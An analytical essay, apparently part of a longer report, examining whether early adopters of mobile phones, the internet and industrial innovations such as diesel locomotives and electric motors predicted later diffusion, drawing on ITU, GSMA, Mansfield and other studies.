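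## Did early mobile phone markets predict the worldwide spread of phones?

Mobile phones reached poor countries within a few years of reaching rich ones, and far more people there bought them than forecasters had expected. The first mobile markets correctly showed that people in other countries would want the phones. They predicted the speed of adoption less well, because a Kenyan buyer in 2005 could get a much cheaper phone, on easier terms, than a Swedish buyer in 1985. Landline adoption was an even worse predictor, because landlines had never reached most poor people.

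### The first markets

A cellular network divides an area into cells, each with its own antenna, so that the same radio frequencies can carry different calls in different places. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s, but regulators delayed its use until about 1980 (Gruber and Verboven, 2001, *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*). Japan opened a network in 1979. Finland followed in 1982 with a system that the Nordic countries shared, and the United States followed in October 1983. Gruber and Verboven report how far adoption had spread in 140 countries by the mid-1990s.

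| Mobile subscriptions per 100 people | End of 1985 | End of 1990 | End of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 1.5 | 5.4 | 22.7 |
| Average of 64 richer countries | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Average of 76 poorer countries | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The United States did not lead in mobile phone adoption, although American engineers had done much of the early work. The country had 5.3 million mobile phones at the end of 1990, or about 2 per 100 people, according to slides from the University of Minnesota. In 1995 the FCC, the American communications regulator, noted that one American in ten had a subscription. That rate was above the average for rich countries but less than half that of the leading country.

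In *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (2000), Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, gave several reasons why Americans were slower to adopt mobile phones. American networks used incompatible systems. Americans paid for the mobile calls they received as well as those they made, so most kept their phones switched off. The most important reason was that local landline calls were free once a household had paid its monthly fee, while a mobile call cost about 25 cents a minute. In Western Europe and Japan, people paid for local landline calls, and a mobile call cost only two or three times as much. Americans also spent 37 minutes a day on the phone, compared with 17 in Finland, so moving their calls to a mobile would have been expensive.

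The incompatible systems probably mattered less than the prices. Gruber and Verboven found that competing systems slowed growth by 6 or 7 percent a year in the analogue period, but the United States was already behind in 1990, when it had a single analogue standard. It later had three competing digital systems, but the estimated effect for digital networks was too imprecise to be sure of. The effect of charging people for incoming calls is also hard to measure. Dewenter and Kruse warn that simple comparisons can be seriously biased, because regulators do not choose such rules independently of market conditions.

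Finland's lead is just as hard to explain. It was not the richest country, and it had essentially two operators until 1998, when Sweden had three and Britain four. The *World Telecommunication Development Report 1999*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), credits Finland's early start, a national liking for new technology, and cheap local landline calls that forced mobile operators to keep their prices low. Cheap landline calls are thus used to explain both Finland's lead and America's delay. Either explanation is reasonable after the fact, but neither would have helped anyone in 1980 predict which country would lead.

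### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters underestimated even the leading markets. Many early American forecasts assumed that only 1 or 2 percent of people would subscribe, according to a 1999 trade article that Hill (2020) reprinted in *#TBT*. In Chicago, where the first American network opened, the operator projected sales of 7,000 to 10,000 subscriptions in the first year. Customers ordered 4,000 to 5,000 within a week, according to Gregson in *Cellular licenses*.

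| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| United States, early estimates: under 1 million subscribers by 1990 | 5.3 million at the end of 1990 |
| United States, 1993: 25 million by 1997 | 25 million by 1995 |
| Australia, at launch: 200,000 within a decade | 250,000 in 1991 |
| Safaricom in Kenya, 2000: 3 million customers in 2020 | 3 million in September 2005 |
| World, 1999: mobile subscriptions pass fixed lines towards the end of the 2000s, or much sooner | 2002 |

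The American forecast of 1993 is the most instructive, because analysts had ten years of domestic data and still expected growth to slow sooner than it did. The Australian example comes from a blog post by Corner (2013). The world forecast, made by the ITU, is hard to call wrong because the ITU said that the crossover could come much sooner if prices fell and a new generation of networks took off. Prices did fall, but the new networks had barely opened by 2002.

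The table doesn't show how common the error was, because people remember forecasts like these for being so far off. The OECD provides better evidence. In a 1999 review of its mostly rich member countries, it noted that growth "continues to exceed most past projections".

The most famous forecast is also one of the worst documented. In the usual story, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in about 1980 how many Americans would have mobile phones in 2000, McKinsey answered 900,000, and AT&T gave up on the market. The best source is Odlyzko's March 2003 article *False Hopes*, which refers to an "infamous McKinsey study" that predicted fewer than a million American users, when the actual number was nearly 100 million. Odlyzko had worked for AT&T and was well placed to hear of such a study, but cited no document.

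Other versions of the story differ. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives 900,000 as the forecast for the United States and 109 million as the actual figure, while the newsletter So What? presents 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. A low forecast also can't be the only reason AT&T was out of the market, because its cellular business went to its former regional companies when the government broke up the firm in 1984. The story is plausible because other American forecasts of the time were about as low, but it is hearsay, and the exact number deserves little weight.

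Odlyzko told this story in an article about the opposite mistake, overestimating demand. The internet's rapid growth in the 1990s had surprised many people, who then accepted unrealistically high forecasts of demand for network capacity. Companies built far more capacity than customers would pay for, and the telecoms crash followed. Investors couldn't tell from the earlier low forecasts how much higher the next ones should be.

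### Kenya and other late starters

Safaricom, now Kenya's largest mobile operator, had about 17,000 customers when it relaunched its network in October 2000, or one for every 1,800 Kenyans. According to NextBillion's *Safaricom Subscribers Hit 3 Million* (2005), the company then hoped to reach 3 million in 2020. It reached that number almost fifteen years early, and by 2016, four years before the target date, it had over 23 million (KPMG, 2016). The target comes from a press release celebrating the milestone, so Safaricom had some reason to recall a modest one, but it would have had to be nearly eight times as high to match the 2016 figure.

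Latin America went from 100,000 mobile subscribers in 1990 to over 39 million in 1999, or about 8 per 100 people (ITU, 2000). By 2011 Safaricom had 17 million customers and 68 percent of the Kenyan market (Safaricom, 2022), which implies about 60 subscriptions per 100 Kenyans. Growth across Africa was very uneven. At the end of 2008 the continent had 40 mobile phones per 100 people, but Somalia had only 7.9 and Ethiopia 3.5, according to *Mobile marvels*, a special report for The Economist (Standage, 2009).

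### Why poor countries adopted so quickly

The first mobile customers received a monthly bill, so operators accepted only people who seemed likely to pay it. The African operator MTN launched on these terms in South Africa in 1994 and considered mobile phones a niche product for business people. Prepaid service removed the need for credit checks because customers bought calling time in advance, eventually in amounts as small as 50 US cents. Safaricom relaunched in 2000 with only prepaid service. In 2003 it began charging by the second and introduced community phones, which people could use without owning a handset.

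Handsets became much cheaper at the same time. The first ones, so heavy that people mounted them in cars, cost about $3,000 in the early 1980s. A basic model cost around $250 in 1997 and $20 in 2009. In a Financial Fortune Media article, Safaricom's chief executive at the relaunch recalled that handsets in Kenya had sold for over 100,000 shillings and that the company sold its first ones for 8,000.

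Standage attributes much of the fall in prices to the early adopters, whose purchases let manufacturers produce on a large scale. Common technical standards also helped. Of the 87 countries with digital networks in 1997, 79 had each chosen a single system, and the European standard GSM became the most widespread. Nokia and Ericsson, which pioneered GSM, took years to develop the technology, but once the standard was settled, the Chinese company ZTE built its first GSM base station in six months. *Entry, standards and competition* found that standardisation led countries to launch digital service sooner and made it spread faster, although operators sharing a standard competed less aggressively on price.

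Competition between operators also raised growth, especially on digital networks, which had room for many more customers than analogue ones. Gruber and Verboven found that most of the effect came in the first year. Where a single operator began as a monopoly, growth often rose a year before the rival arrived, perhaps because the monopolist cut prices to sign people up first. Standage's comparison of Ethiopia and Somalia also suggests that competition helps phones spread. Ethiopia had a government monopoly, while more than a dozen operators competed in Somalia, which had twice as many phones per person despite a civil war and no functioning government. Two countries can't prove that competition made the difference, but Somalia had no other obvious advantage.

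The shortage of landlines left many people waiting for a phone. In Cambodia, civil war had destroyed much of the fixed network, and landmines made it dangerous to lay new wires. Mobile service arrived in late 1992, and within a year it had more subscribers than the fixed network. Gruber and Verboven found more generally that mobile use grew faster in countries with long waiting lists for landlines. But countries with many landlines also tended to have more mobile phones, so a lack of landlines helped mobile phones spread only where people could pay for one and had no other way to get a phone.

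### Landlines and mobile phones as guides

On the estimates by Fink and colleagues described earlier, the landline telephone reached late countries about 91 years after early ones, while the gap for mobile phones was 8 years. A forecaster in the 1980s who expected mobile phones to spread like landlines would have predicted far too long a delay.

Landline use was also a poor guide to how many people would eventually use mobile phones. Gruber and Verboven describe a study in which Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (1998) counted only literate city dwellers who could afford basic telephone service as potential mobile customers. This limit came from interviews with people in the industry. It excluded people like the villagers Standage visited in eastern Uganda in 2009. Women there had started selling calls on shared phones in 2003, and by 2009 many of their neighbours had their own phones.

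Finland was a better guide to how widespread mobile phones could become. By 1998 it had more mobile subscriptions than landlines, even though its landline network was extensive. The ITU concluded that a family that had once needed one line might come to own a phone for each member. A forecaster who accepted this in 1999 would have estimated the potential market by counting people instead of households.

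The mobile leaders were much less useful for predicting how fast phones would spread elsewhere. Ten years after launch, the richer countries in Gruber and Verboven's data averaged 7.3 subscriptions per 100 people, while the six poorer countries with networks that old averaged 0.7. Shifting a rich country's adoption curve to a poor country's launch date would therefore have predicted far too many phones in the 1990s. Once prepaid service and cheap handsets arrived, growth in poor countries was fast whether they had launched early or late, so the calendar year predicted growth better than the number of years since launch.

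### Did developing countries follow a different curve?

Gruber and Verboven fitted logistic curves to mobile phone subscriptions in 140 countries between 1981 and 1997. Subscriptions grew slightly faster in countries that started late than in those that started early. At that rate, countries would not all reach the same level until 2014, or 2019 if the model also allowed for income and landlines. In a more flexible version of the model, most of the difference in countries' initial levels would persist.

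Few countries had come near the ceiling on mobile phone adoption, so the researchers could not estimate it. They assumed that adoption would level off at 45 percent of the population in every country. Other ceilings gave similar results for how quickly countries caught up.

The predicted timing of the catch-up has proved more accurate than the predicted ceiling. Standage's totals imply that developing countries went from 3 or 4 subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 to more than 50 at the start of 2009, while rich countries went from under 50 to over 80. The gap was closing at roughly the predicted pace, but both groups had already passed the 45 percent ceiling.

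Rouvinen (2006), in *Diffusion of digital mobile telephony*, modelled the spread of digital mobile phones with a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off more gradually than the logistic. After controlling for other factors, growth rates did not differ significantly between developing and developed countries. Growth was faster in countries that entered later, which is the same direction of effect that Gruber and Verboven found. Market size and the number of existing users mattered more in developing countries.

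The similarity appears only after the model accounts for differences in income, openness, competition and other factors, which a forecaster would also have had to predict, so it does not mean that the same curve could have been used to forecast both Finland and Kenya. *Entry, standards and competition* adds that estimates from such comparisons can be biased, because countries that launch early differ from those that launch late in ways that also affect growth.

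### More subscriptions than people

Safaricom passed 50 million customers in Kenya in July 2025 (Socky, 2025, *Safaricom hits 50 million users ahead of 25th anniversary*). It had about 65 percent of the market, so Kenya had roughly 77 million subscriptions for some 57 million people, or about 135 per 100 people.

Official figures measure the number of SIM cards, the chips that identify a subscription to the network. Many people have more than one, perhaps because calls within a network are cheaper, coverage varies, or they have a separate phone for work. If every user has two cards, subscriptions reach 100 per 100 people when only half the population has a phone, and they can keep rising without any new users. In 2009, when there were over 4 billion subscriptions in the world, the head of the equipment maker Ericsson estimated that about 3.6 billion people had a mobile phone.

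When people share phones, subscriptions understate how many people can make a call. GrameenPhone in Bangladesh had about 220,000 "telephone ladies", village women who sold calls to their neighbours. They made up less than 3 percent of its customers but accounted for as much as a third of its calls. Subscriptions may understate access in the early years and overstate it later, which would make a later adopter's adoption curve look steeper than it is.

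Subscriptions also don't measure depth of use. In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, Comin argues that people in rich countries have found more uses for technologies like the mobile phone. On that view, leapfrogging is exceptional because experience with an older technology usually helps people find uses for the next. Lower spending per user in poorer countries is only weak evidence that people there use their phones less. In 2008 operators earned about $51 a month from the average American customer, $10 in Kenya and $6.50 in India, but Indian calls cost only about 2 cents a minute, so $6.50 could buy more than five hours of talking.

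### M-Pesa and the limits of a new leader

Kenya adopted mobile phones late but led in using them to send money. Safaricom launched M-Pesa, its mobile money service, in 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a small shop, and receives credit on the phone. The customer can then send the credit by text message to someone else, who collects cash from another agent. M-Pesa had over 25 million subscribers by 2016, and in 2025 it still served 90 percent of Kenya's mobile money account holders, according to Semafor's *Safaricom targets 70 million subscribers by 2030*.

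Copies of M-Pesa had mixed results. The operator Vodacom launched M-Pesa in Tanzania in 2008, and the service grew slowly at first but later became widely used. Vodacom also introduced it in South Africa in 2010 but attracted few customers and closed it in 2016.

Two differences probably explain much of this. A transfer service is most useful when the people its users want to pay already have it, and Safaricom served about two-thirds of Kenya's mobile customers. More South Africans also had bank accounts, so fewer needed a new way to send money. A forecaster relying on Kenya's experience would have needed to know how people in each country already sent money home, and whether one operator had enough customers and agents to offer something better.

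## Did the first countries online predict worldwide internet use?

Most of the world's internet users first got online with mobile phones, whereas people in the first internet countries had started with computers and landlines. Early use in those countries correctly predicted that people almost everywhere would want access. It was a less reliable guide to how soon poor countries would get access, and even less reliable for predicting what people would do online and what governments would let them see.

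### Thirty years of growth

In 1995 about one American in ten used the internet, compared with fewer than one person in a hundred worldwide. By 2001 half of American households had access. Ackermann, Angus and Raschky (2017), in *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform*, put worldwide use at the turn of the millennium below 5 percent. The table gives later figures for 2005 and 2018 from ITU, and for 2015 from *Key Findings* (2015), a summary of the yearly report by the Broadband Commission, a United Nations body that promotes internet access.

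| Share of people online | Developed countries | Developing countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 51.3% | 7.7% | about 16% |
| 2015 | 82.2% | 35.3% | 43.4% |
| 2018 | 80.9% | 45.3% | 51.2% |

The slight fall in internet use in developed countries after 2015 is probably due to revised data, since the two estimates come from editions published in different years and there is no sign that people were going offline.

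ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, now use the internet. The share is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put the low-income share at 23 percent. ITU has since raised its estimate of worldwide users in 2025 by about 100 million, so part of the increase in the low-income share may come from better data.

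Adoption in the first countries online predicted almost perfectly whether other countries would adopt the internet at all. The main exception is North Korea, where perhaps a few thousand people have access. Early adoption was a much less reliable guide to timing. Fink and colleagues estimated that the internet reached late countries only about eight years after it reached early ones, but the gap in widespread use was longer. Developing countries as a group still had a smaller share of people online in 2018 than developed countries had in 2005, a delay of more than 13 years. The share of people online in low-income countries today is roughly what it was in the United States in the late 1990s.

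Ackermann and colleagues estimated much faster adoption using a different measure, active internet addresses per person. They recorded which addresses were active in 1,647 cities between 2006 and 2012 and fitted logistic curves to all the countries together. Adoption took an average of 16.1 years to go from 1 to 99 percent of its ceiling, which they put at 0.32 addresses per person, or about one for a household of three. They also estimated that some countries would not reach the ceiling for decades.

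The 16-year figure is a poor basis for forecasting the share of people online. It covers cities, and 82 percent of urban residents worldwide use the internet, still well above the 63 percent of rural residents who do. Addresses are also a crude measure of how many people are online, because a family's devices usually share one address at home and a mobile operator can put thousands of customers behind a single address. The method could therefore easily miss people who go online only by phone.

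### Forecasts from 2015

In 2015 many observers thought that the internet's growth was nearing its end. The Broadband Commission's *State of Broadband* concluded that "we have reached a transition point in the growth of the Internet". The commission had reason to be cautious, because in 2011 it had set targets of 60 percent of the world and 50 percent of the developing world online by 2015, and both were far out of reach. Facebook, which wanted to bring more people online, forecast the four-billionth user for 2019, assuming that growth would continue at the 2014 rate of 6.6 percent a year.

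| Forecast made in 2015 | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Four billion users in 2019 (Facebook) | 2019 |
| Four billion users, unlikely before 2020 (Broadband Commission) | 2019 |
| 60% of the world online, unlikely before 2021 (Broadband Commission) | 2020 |
| 50% of the developing world online, unlikely before 2020 (Broadband Commission) | 2019 or 2020 |

The date when internet users reached four billion is fairly certain. ITU (2018) counted 3.9 billion users at the end of 2018. *51% of the World’s Population Is Now Online, But Growth Is Slowing* (Kelleher, 2019) reports a separate count by the investor Mary Meeker of about 3.8 billion for that year. By 2020 the total was about 4.7 billion, or 60 percent of the world's population. More than half of people in developing countries must have been online by then too, because even if everyone in developed countries had been online, a 60 percent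 world share would have required about 52 percent elsewhere.

The commission was therefore too pessimistic, but only by about a year, and the pandemic gave people an unforeseeable reason to go online in 2020. This is a much better record than the early mobile phone forecasts or the IEA's electricity forecasts. However, it is weak evidence about whether early adopters predict later use, because a forecaster could get these dates right without looking at any leading country. Facebook's *State of Connectivity 2015* (2016) reported 3.2 billion users at the end of 2015 and growth of 200 to 300 million a year over the previous decade. At that rate, the total would reach four billion between the second half of 2018 and the end of 2019.

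The supposed slowdown came mostly from measuring growth in percent. Adding 300 million users is 20 percent growth from a base of 1.5 billion, but only 10 percent from a base of 3 billion. On a logistic curve the percentage rate falls from the first year, so a falling rate does not show that the ceiling is near. In absolute numbers, growth did not slow. The world gained about 280 million users a year between 2015 and 2026, close to the top of the earlier range.

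The commission made a larger mistake about the ceiling on internet use. It described use in the developed world, then at 82 percent, as "approaching saturation". Use in high-income countries is now at 93 percent. The two groups of countries are not quite the same, but many of the people who were offline in 2015 evidently went online within a decade. A forecaster who took 82 percent as the ceiling for the leading countries and applied it to everyone else would have set it too low, as forecasters usually do with ceilings.

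### Networks without users

Some people are offline because no network reaches them, and others because they do not use the network that does. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), a report by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, calls these groups the coverage gap and the usage gap. The GSMA put the coverage gap at 4 percent of the world's population in 2024 and the usage gap at 38 percent.

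The usage gap includes many people who are online, because the GSMA counts as users only those who go online with a mobile device of their own. This is why GSMA (2026) reports 3.4 billion non-users while ITU finds only 2 billion people offline. According to *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge*, another 710 million people went online in 2024 with shared phones, and others have only a fixed connection. ITU's count is the better measure of how many people are online at all, though the GSMA's is more useful for estimating how many can go online whenever they like.

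Africa shows that coverage can be a poor predictor of use. According to GSMA figures in TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, the share of Africans without mobile internet coverage fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024, while the share who had coverage but didn't use it grew by nearly 20 points to 64 percent. Coverage therefore rose by 32 points, but the share of people using mobile internet on their own device rose only from about 15 to 27 percent. The newest figures, in GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026), put that share at 28 percent. Operators built networks much faster than potential customers became able to pay for phones, much as power lines in Rwanda and Kenya ran past houses that stayed unconnected.

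In the GSMA's surveys of low- and middle-income countries, the biggest barrier to internet use is the cost of a handset, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled handset cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44 percent of a month's income, and 76 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The GSMA has a commercial interest in cheaper phones and lower taxes on them, but these percentages make its ranking believable.

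People who were offline in the leading countries had different reasons. Of the American adults who did not use the internet in 2013, 34 percent said it was not relevant to them and 32 percent said it was hard to use. Only 19 percent mentioned cost, and 7 percent a lack of access. Most of the last Americans to go online could have done so earlier if they had wanted to, so their history does not help predict when a Malawian farmer will be able to afford a smartphone.

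Prices may not keep falling, either. The GSMA estimated that almost 1.6 billion people who live within coverage but do not use it could afford a $30 smartphone. Then demand from AI data centres pushed up the price of memory chips. By early 2026 the chips cost more than twice as much as two quarters earlier, and their price rose by another 80 to 90 percent in the next quarter. This has made cheap phones more expensive. Later adopters usually pay less than early adopters did, but the two groups compete for the same components.

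### Phones instead of computers

In the 1990s an internet user needed a computer and usually a landline. A forecaster who assumed this would continue would have concluded from the number of households with either in poor countries that most people there would stay offline for a very long time. By 2010 the world had 17.2 landlines and 78 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, according to figures in *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (Trotman and Zhang, 2013). Trotman and Zhang extrapolated past internet growth to estimate how large search engines would need to be, but recognised that past data could not be used to estimate how big a jump in use phones might cause. Mobile connections now make up 84 percent of all broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries.

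A phone is enough for messages, videos and payments but awkward for writing a long report or a computer program. Two countries with equal shares of people online may therefore differ a good deal in what those people can do. Services also developed differently where phones came first. In Saudi Arabia, women who faced restrictions on travel and work sold clothes, cosmetics and food from home through Instagram and WhatsApp. An American selling clothes online in 1998 would have needed a website and a way to take card payments.

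How much people use the internet is harder to compare. Mobile data traffic averages 20 gigabytes a month per subscription in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones, but the full difference is larger because these figures leave out home connections, which people in rich countries use for much of their browsing. Yet Indian mobile users already averaged 19.5 gigabytes a month in 2022, because data there was exceptionally cheap and few homes had a fixed line. A forecaster would not have expected that figure from the leading countries' history or from India's income.

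### China's separate internet

China is the clearest example of a country that nearly matched the leaders' internet use without copying their network. It connected to the internet in 1994. By the official count, the share of its population online rose from less than 2 percent (22.5 million people) at the end of 2000 to about 80 percent by 2025, roughly the developed countries' share in 2018.

Internet users in China have access to quite different sites and services. A system of filters called the Great Firewall blocks Facebook, YouTube, most Google services and many foreign news sites. Chinese companies must also remove forbidden material from their own services and link accounts to users' real identities. Some people get around the filters with virtual private networks, but most use domestic services such as WeChat, which combines messaging, payments and thousands of small programs in one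 app.

The filters protected Chinese companies from foreign competitors, though they may not be the only reason those companies succeeded. In South Korea, where people are free to use American services, the local app KakaoTalk is still the most popular messaging app. Countries can therefore differ in which services people use even without filters, but differences in what people can read mostly result from policy. Saudi Arabia, for example, did not let the public online until 1999, after it had set up a central filter. By 2023, 99 percent of its people were online. Censorship evidently did not stop people in China or Saudi Arabia from adopting the internet.

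Many people in the leading countries had expected the internet to be open wherever it spread. In a speech in March 2000, US President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control it to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". In the same speech, he forecast that the number of internet addresses in China would pass 20 million that year, which was about right, judging by the official count of users. He was wrong about how access would affect the government's control over information, and a more accurate forecast of adoption would not have corrected that error.

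Even among mostly rich countries, the economic changes that accompanied internet use differed by industry. Ackermann and colleagues compared 411 regions in middle- and high-income countries and found that a 10 percent rise in internet addresses per person was associated with a 0.8 percent rise in output per person. As use grew, retail, repairs and hairdressing tended to do better, while publishing, news and film production did worse, perhaps because customers could now buy those services from elsewhere. These are correlations, so the internet may not have caused the gains or the losses. But to predict the economic effects, a forecaster who knew how many people in a region would go online would still have needed to know which industries they worked in.

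## Do leading firms show what other firms will adopt?

Early adopters often showed which new methods other firms in their industry and country would eventually use. Such firms should be a better guide to each other than countries are, because they obey the same laws, buy from the same suppliers and watch each other closely. But the methods typically took a decade or more to spread, and firms that adopted one method early were often late to adopt the next.

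### Twelve innovations in four industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield's classic 1961 study traced when each major firm in four American industries first used twelve innovations. These included the continuous mining machine in coal, the wide strip mill in steel, the diesel locomotive on the railroads and the high-speed bottle filler in brewing. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports that it took five to ten years, on average, for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation. Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, adds that it generally took more than ten years for all of them to begin. The sample excluded small firms, which tend to adopt later, so diffusion through whole industries was probably slower still.

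Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, gives even longer times for the railroads.

| Railroad innovation | Years until all major railroads had begun to use it |
|---|---|
| Diesel locomotive | about 15 |
| Steam locomotive with a four-wheel trailing truck | about 20 |
| Mikado steam locomotive | about 25 |
| Centralized traffic control | about 25 |
| Car retarders (track brakes for sorting freight cars) | about 30 |

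To explain the differences in speed, Mansfield assumed that a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation when more of its rivals already use it and when it is more profitable, and less likely when it costs more. Under these assumptions, adoption follows a logistic curve. He measured profitability by dividing the time in which firms required an investment to pay for itself by the time the innovation took to do so. If firms required six years and a machine took four, its score was 1.5. He measured cost as a percentage of the firm's total assets.

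Profitability and cost explained about nine-tenths of the variation in speed, but a close fit was fairly easy to get. The version of the equation in the railroad study has six coefficients (one for each industry, plus one each for profitability and cost), and Mansfield estimated them from only twelve innovations.

Equally profitable and costly innovations still spread at different speeds in different industries. Spreading from 10 to 90 percent of major firms took about fourteen years less in brewing than on the railroads. Mansfield suggested that conservative managers, poor finances and the attitudes of railway labour might have slowed the railroads. The railroads were also slower than steel and coal firms, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

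A forecaster using Mansfield's equation needs to know how profitable the innovation will be for firms that have not tried it. The leaders' results are the obvious evidence, but they go out of date. Metcalfe points out that an innovation's price and quality change as it spreads, partly because its makers learn from their customers. Makers of the older technology may improve their product too, as builders of sailing ships did when steamships appeared. Each change alters the profit the next firm can expect, so the adoption curve may not be logistic even if Mansfield's account of why firms adopt is right.

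The leaders' results are also likely to be better than other firms can expect. In the industries that economists have studied, the firms with the most to gain from an innovation tended to adopt it first. Suppose a machine saves its first ten users 20 percent of their costs. The eleventh firm may have held back because it would save only 5 percent, in which case the leaders' results give its managers little reason to change their minds.

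### Is it always the same firms?

Large firms were often the first to try something new. Mansfield traced ten major railroad innovations to the company that introduced each one. The four largest railroads carried 32 percent of the freight but accounted for 65 percent of the innovations. He then checked whether an equation based on the steel and oil industries could have predicted that share. It gave 54 percent, which is reasonably close, but with ten innovations the test could have detected only a very large error.

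Large firms may adopt first because they have more chances to try new equipment, even if they are no more open to new ideas than small firms. A railroad with 2,000 locomotives replaces some of them every year and can try a new type on one route, while a railroad with 20 may not need a new locomotive for years.

The largest firms are not always the first to adopt a technology. In one well-known case, McLouth, a small Michigan steelmaker, installed the first basic oxygen furnace in the United States in 1954, about a decade before US Steel, the largest company in the industry.

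Mansfield found only a weak tendency for the same firms to adopt first each time, and it was weaker still when the innovations appeared many years apart. Countries, however, adopt in much the same order from one technology to the next. A country's income and schooling change slowly and affect how soon it adopts nearly any technology, whereas a firm's gain from a particular machine depends on details such as the age of its equipment. A forecaster should therefore look for the firms that would profit most from the new technology, which may not be the ones that adopted first last time.

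Other traits are less reliable guides. Across fourteen innovations, Mansfield found no consistent link between how early a firm adopted and its growth, profits or managers' age. But in a later review he reported that firms with younger and better-educated managers adopted sooner, at least in industries with suitable data. The two findings on age are hard to reconcile without knowing which industries each covers.

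### From the first machine to full use

After a firm first adopts a new technology, it can take years to switch over fully. Mansfield followed 30 randomly chosen American railroads as they replaced steam locomotives with diesels. Diesels took an average of nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent of a railroad's locomotives. Six railroads needed only three or four years, and three needed fourteen or more. Counting every railroad with at least one diesel as an adopter would have made diesels look nearly universal when steam engines still pulled many of the trains.

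Battisti and Stoneman's *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology* found the same pattern in the adoption of computer-controlled machine tools by British engineering and metalworking firms. Many years after the tools arrived, most firms could be using them while only a small part of the industry's output was made with them. The tools also tended to spread within firms later than between firms.

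The arithmetic is simple if all firms are the same size:

share of industry output = share of firms using the technology × average share of output that those firms make with it

If 80 percent of firms use a machine tool, each for a quarter of its output, and the firms are the same size, the tool makes only 20 percent of the industry's output. When firms differ in size, the share of firms using the tool can also understate its use. If one firm in ten uses the tool, but that firm makes half the industry's output and uses the tool for all of it, the tool makes 50 percent of the industry's output. Someone forecasting sales of the tool, or its effect on jobs, needs the share of output.

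Whether the gap closes by itself depends on why firms hold back. Most earlier research assumed that firms were still learning and would use the new method more over time until it replaced the old one. *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies* (Battisti and Stoneman, 2005) tested the alternative that firms use a technology only where it is profitable, and the data on machine tools were consistent with it. If so, a workshop that makes both long runs of simple parts and single complicated ones may permanently keep its old machines for some jobs. Similarly, *E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK* (Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman) found that differences in e-business use in 2000 reflected firms' size, their other innovations and their workers' skills, none of which changes quickly.

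Firms that started late tended to catch up. Mansfield reports that once they began, they replaced the old method faster than early starters had, probably because by then they knew more about how well the new one worked. In the European Central Bank study, later adopters of business technologies were no faster, but both findings could be true. Mansfield compared how quickly individual firms extended their use of a technology, whereas the study compared countries by the share of firms using one.

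### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

Even full use of a technology may bring little benefit until firms reorganise around it. The economic historian Paul David argued this in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were then puzzled that computers had spread widely without any visible rise in productivity. David answered that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity in American factories.

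In a steam-powered factory, a single large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network's retelling of David's argument, owners therefore built factories with many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if another order would have suited the work better.

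The first factories to electrify mostly kept this layout. Some owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, and others used several motors, each driving a group of machines through a shorter shaft. Either change somewhat reduced fuel use and friction. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then be a cheap single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of production, and a worker could run one machine without turning all the shafts.

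Most owners needed a new building to get these gains, and replacing a working one made little sense until it wore out or the firm needed to expand. By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, and took roughly two more decades to supply half.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) link a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories designed around electric power, which needed less capital and produced more per worker. Their measure, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined), grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in manufacturing in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread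 of electric motors.

The attribution is statistical, and factory owners had another reason to save labour at the time, because wages rose as the war and then new laws cut immigration from Europe. Later economic historians have also questioned how special electricity was. Moser and Nicholas, in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), studied citations to patents from the 1920s and found that the electrical patents were broad and original, but that later inventions citing them came from a narrower range of fields than one would expect for a technology that transformed the whole economy. Nicholas Crafts objected to the comparison with computers, estimating that they were already adding more to American growth before 1995 than electricity had at a similar stage, and that economists had therefore expected too much of computers too soon.

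These objections weaken the claim that every major technology needs about forty years to pay off, but they do not affect the account of how factories changed. That account implies that a visitor to the leading electric factories in 1900 could have correctly predicted that other factories would electrify. However, most of the leaders had not yet worked out the best way to use electric motors, so a visitor who judged by their results would have underestimated the eventual gains.

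### Are other firms falling further behind?

The productivity gap between leading firms and others widened in the 2000s, although it should eventually narrow if the best methods spread from the leaders to the rest. *The best versus the rest*, by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, used company accounts from more than twenty mostly rich countries to compare the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry, called the frontier, with all the others. The frontier was selected again each year, so its members could change.

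| Average yearly growth in output per worker, 2001–2013 | Frontier firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Business services | 3.6% | 0.4% |

At those rates, frontier firms' lead over other firms grew by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 45 percent in services over the twelve years. The gap widened most in information and communication services. It remained after Andrews and colleagues accounted for how much capital firms used and how far they could raise prices above costs, so these two factors don't fully explain it.

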